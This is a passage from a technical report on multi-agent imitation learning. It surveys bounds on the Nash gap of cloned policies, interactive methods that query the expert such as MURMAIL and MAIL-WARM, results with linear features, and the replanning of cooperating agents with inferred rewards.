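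In their counterexample, two agents move between three states and share the same reward. The experts always choose a₁, spend a third of their time in each state, and earn an average of 2/3 per step. If agent 2 always chooses a₂ instead, the pair still spends a third of its time in each state but earns −1 per step. Agent 2 could therefore gain at least

(5/3) / (1 − γ)

by returning to the experts' action, which is about 16.7 for γ = 0.9. The agents lose this much even if nobody deviates, so the value gap would also reveal the failure. An adversarial classifier that receives only states as input can't tell these two pairs of policies apart.

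Bergerault and colleagues found a favourable case too. A policy is *dominant* if it is best for an agent whatever the others do. If every expert has a dominant policy, the Nash gap of n cloned policies is at most

2nε / (1 − γ)²

where ε is the copying error, measured as the difference between the learned and expert action probabilities, averaged over the states that the experts visit. With two agents, ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the bound is 4, compared with a largest possible gap of 20. With γ = 0.99, it rises to 400, which is useless because the gap can't exceed 200. No coverage of rare states is necessary, because no policy serves a deviating agent better than the expert's own, and that policy mostly stays in familiar states.

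Few of the interactions in this report have dominant policies. The best side of the road depends on the other driver, and a cook's best next step depends on who is at the sink. For games without dominant policies, Bergerault and colleagues add a term for how much an agent's best response can change when the others' policies contain a copying error. In the stag hunt, the equilibrium where both hunters choose Stag tolerates much larger errors than the one where both choose Hare. If the experts always choose Stag, it remains a hunter's best choice until the partner's copy picks Hare more than 75% of the time, whereas if they always choose Hare, it remains best only until the partner's copy picks Stag more than 25% of the time.

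A designer can't generally work out the Nash gap from the imitation error alone. Bergerault and colleagues proved that finding the smallest Nash gap compatible with a given error is at least as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium, even when the game is fully known. Their guarantees all concern policies that copy or match behaviour, and none assumes the learner has found the right reward.

### What no learner can get from recordings

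In Tang and colleagues' game, a learner that knew the dynamics could avoid the problem by steering back to the recorded path. In *Learning Equilibria from Data*, Freihaut, Viano and colleagues (2025) constructed a zero-sum game where knowing the dynamics doesn't help. Each joint action in an unrecorded state leads to a different new state, and the recordings don't show which of these states are dangerous. For any learning algorithm that uses only recordings, there is a game of this kind in which its expected Nash gap is at least 1/(1 − γ), even with unlimited data.

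They also gave the first bound on how much data cloning needs when it can succeed. The Nash gap is at most proportional to C/√N, where N is the number of recorded trajectories and C is a coefficient that compares how often a best response to the learned policies would reach a state with how often the experts visit it. If a best response spends half its time in a state where the experts spend 1% of theirs, the ratio is 50, and the learner needs about 2,500 times as much data for the same guarantee as it would with a ratio of 1. If the experts never visit the state, the ratio is infinite.

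*Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data*, a follow-up by Freihaut, Viano and colleagues (2025), used a game of only three states to show that recording the states a sensible opponent would visit isn't enough. At the start, player 2 chooses between a state where nothing happens and one where the two play a version of matching pennies. Each player secretly picks one of two sides, and the result depends on whether they match. This version favours player 1, so an expert player 2 always chooses the state where nothing happens.

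A copy of player 1 therefore has no examples of how to randomise in the matching game. Player 2 can now enter that game and exploit the copy, although entering would have been a mistake against the original expert. In a game of H steps, any method that learns only from these recordings can have a Nash gap of at least (H − 1)/60. To rule this out, the recordings have to cover states that an opponent would enter only to exploit a flawed copy.

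### Asking the expert

If the recordings don't cover these states, the learner can ask the expert what it would do there. Tang and colleagues proposed BLADES, which tries every possible deviation, asks for the expert's recommendations in the states that follow, and trains on the answers. A companion method, MALICE, doesn't query the expert but requires recordings of every state, and it gives more weight to the states that a deviation would reach more often. Both methods remove the 1/β from the bound, which leaves 0.2 in the earlier example.

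Tang and colleagues did not test either method in experiments, and trying every deviation is usually impossible. An agent with three actions and 20 states has about 3.5 billion fixed policies to switch to. Later methods avoid this search:

| Method | What it needs | Increase in expert data when the permitted Nash gap halves |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning | Recordings of every state that a best response to any policy can reach | 4 times |
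| MAIL-BRO | An expert to ask, and a procedure that returns best responses | 16 times |
| MURMAIL | An expert to ask, and practice in the game | 256 times |
| MAIL-WARM | An expert to ask, and practice in the game | 4 times |

The last column follows from the proven upper bounds. *Learning Equilibria from Data* presents both MAIL-BRO and MURMAIL. In each round, MAIL-BRO obtains the best response to the learner's current policy, plays it, and asks the expert about a state that it reaches. This assumes access to a procedure that returns the best response, which is a strong assumption because the best response depends on a reward the learner doesn't know. MURMAIL doesn't need that procedure. It trains an opponent to seek out states where the learner's policy differs most from the expert's, then corrects the policy there. It needs so many answers from the expert because it trains a new opponent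 in every round.

MAIL-WARM, from the follow-up paper, explores before copying the experts. It keeps one expert in place and trains the other player to reach each state at each time step, without using the game's real reward (*reward-free* exploration). It then plays a random mixture of these exploring policies against the expert and records what the expert does. After repeating this with the roles reversed, it clones both experts from the new recordings.

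Freihaut and colleagues proved that no method can do better than halving the gap each time the data quadruples. But the bound contains S³A³H⁷, where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and H the number of steps. For 72 states, four actions and ten steps, this is more than 200 trillion, so the bound describes how the method scales but doesn't realistically estimate how much data it needs.

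The follow-up paper tested the methods in a race on a three-by-three grid, where the first player to reach a corner scores 1 and the other loses 1. The game has 72 states, given by the two players' positions. The expert policies came from a program that computes Nash equilibria. The Nash gap of cloned policies stayed constant as the data grew, although it was smaller when the recordings came from a mix of several equilibria, which covered more states. MURMAIL and MAIL-WARM both reduced the gap, and MAIL-WARM needed far fewer answers. In Freihaut and colleagues' earlier experiments, cloning could be more efficient than MURMAIL when the recordings covered the relevant states.

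A program can be queried about any position, but querying a person is harder. With MAIL-WARM, the second cook would have to keep working while somebody deliberately steered the kitchen towards every state it can reach, including dangerous ones such as a fire.

### Similar states instead of more questions

The impossibility results treat every state as unrelated to every other. But a person who has seen a cook step around a wet patch by the sink can guess what the cook will do about one by the door. In *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation*, Viano, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let learners generalize between states in a similar way in *linear Markov games*. They assume that the rewards and the dynamics, once averaged over the expert opponent's actions, are both linear in d known features of the state and the agent's own action.

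The recordings then have to cover the features that a deviation would produce, which is easier than covering every state. The features can't be too coarse, though. If every state had the same features, any recording would cover them, but the learner couldn't describe a game in which actions have different consequences. Viano and colleagues also assume that policies based on the features can closely approximate the experts' own policies.

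When the recordings don't cover the necessary features, the interactive method asks the expert. The exploring player earns an artificial reward for reaching poorly covered combinations of features, and the method clones the expert's responses. The number of responses it needs depends on d but not on the number of states, and still only quadruples when the permitted Nash gap halves.

Viano and colleagues repeated the grid race with three sets of features. Cloning failed with one feature per state-action pair and with 80 features based on the players' relative positions, but its Nash gap fell to zero with 262 features from a linear neural network. The interactive method succeeded with the first two sets and learned faster with the 80 features. Good features can therefore make extra questions unnecessary, but designers can't easily tell in advance which features will.

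They also built a version with neural networks for larger games, outside the scope of their proofs. In Tic-Tac-Toe, it greatly reduced the Nash gap, while ordinary cloning did not. In Connect 4, computing the gap would take too long, so they measured how often the learned first player won. The opponents were an approximate best response and a perfect solver with five levels of added noise:

| Opponent | Interactive method | Cloning |
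|---|---|---|
| Approximate best response | 21% | 0% |
| Solver, noise level 1 | 32% | 0% |
| Solver, noise level 2 | 60% | 5% |
| Solver, noise level 3 | 81% | 21% |
| Solver, noise level 4 | 92% | 40% |
| Solver, noise level 5 | 97% | 54% |

The first player can always force a win in Connect 4, so a perfect copy of the expert would score 100% in every row. The interactive method is clearly better, but a strong opponent still beats or draws with it in most games.

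### Replanning with an inferred reward

All these experiments used copied policies. An agent that has learned a reward function could instead make a new plan when it reaches an unfamiliar state. Suppose the second cook leaves a pan of oil smoking, which never happened while the robot was watching. A robot that has learned how much the cooks dislike burnt food and damaged pans could work out that it should turn off the heat.

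A result by Freihaut and Ramponi shows what this requires. Suppose the agents compute a Nash equilibrium of the inferred game and then play it in the real one. The most that anyone can gain by deviating depends on the errors in the inferred rewards and dynamics, weighted by how often the agents reach each state with and without the deviation. If the dynamics are exact and no reward is wrong by more than e, the Nash gap is at most

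2e / (1 − γ)

With e = 0.05 and γ = 0.9, the formula gives 1. It doesn't depend on how often the experts visited a state, so an accurate reward can protect agents even in states the experts never entered. But the reward has to be accurate in those states too, and recordings provide evidence about them only if those states share features with ones the experts visited.

In Tang and colleagues' game, agents with the true reward would find the second path, take it from the start, and earn H − 2, whereas the experts earn 0. An agent that had to infer the reward would have no data about that path, because every recorded state is worth 0. The impossibility result of Freihaut and colleagues also applies to learners that infer a reward and then replan, because they too learn policies from recordings. To avoid this result, a learner needs some prior knowledge that limits which rewards are possible.

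The choice of equilibrium is another difficulty. Tang and colleagues describe two experts who always choose a₁ and earn 1 each. They would earn 2 each if both chose a₂, and nothing if their choices differed. An observer might infer that matching on either action earns each agent 1. Choosing at random is an equilibrium of that inferred game, but in the real game it earns each agent 0.75 on average, and either could earn 1 by always choosing a₂ if the other kept choosing at random. That possible gain of 0.25 is the Nash gap, which would be zero for exact copies of the experts. Tang and colleagues conclude that recovering a single reward may not be enough, and aim instead for policies with a small regret gap under every reward in a class.

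An agent could reduce this risk by copying the experts in states that the recordings cover and replanning only when a deviation leads to a state they don't cover. It would still have to predict what its partner will do in that new state. For example, if the robot and the cook both turn to the smoking pan at the same time, they may collide, which they had always avoided before.
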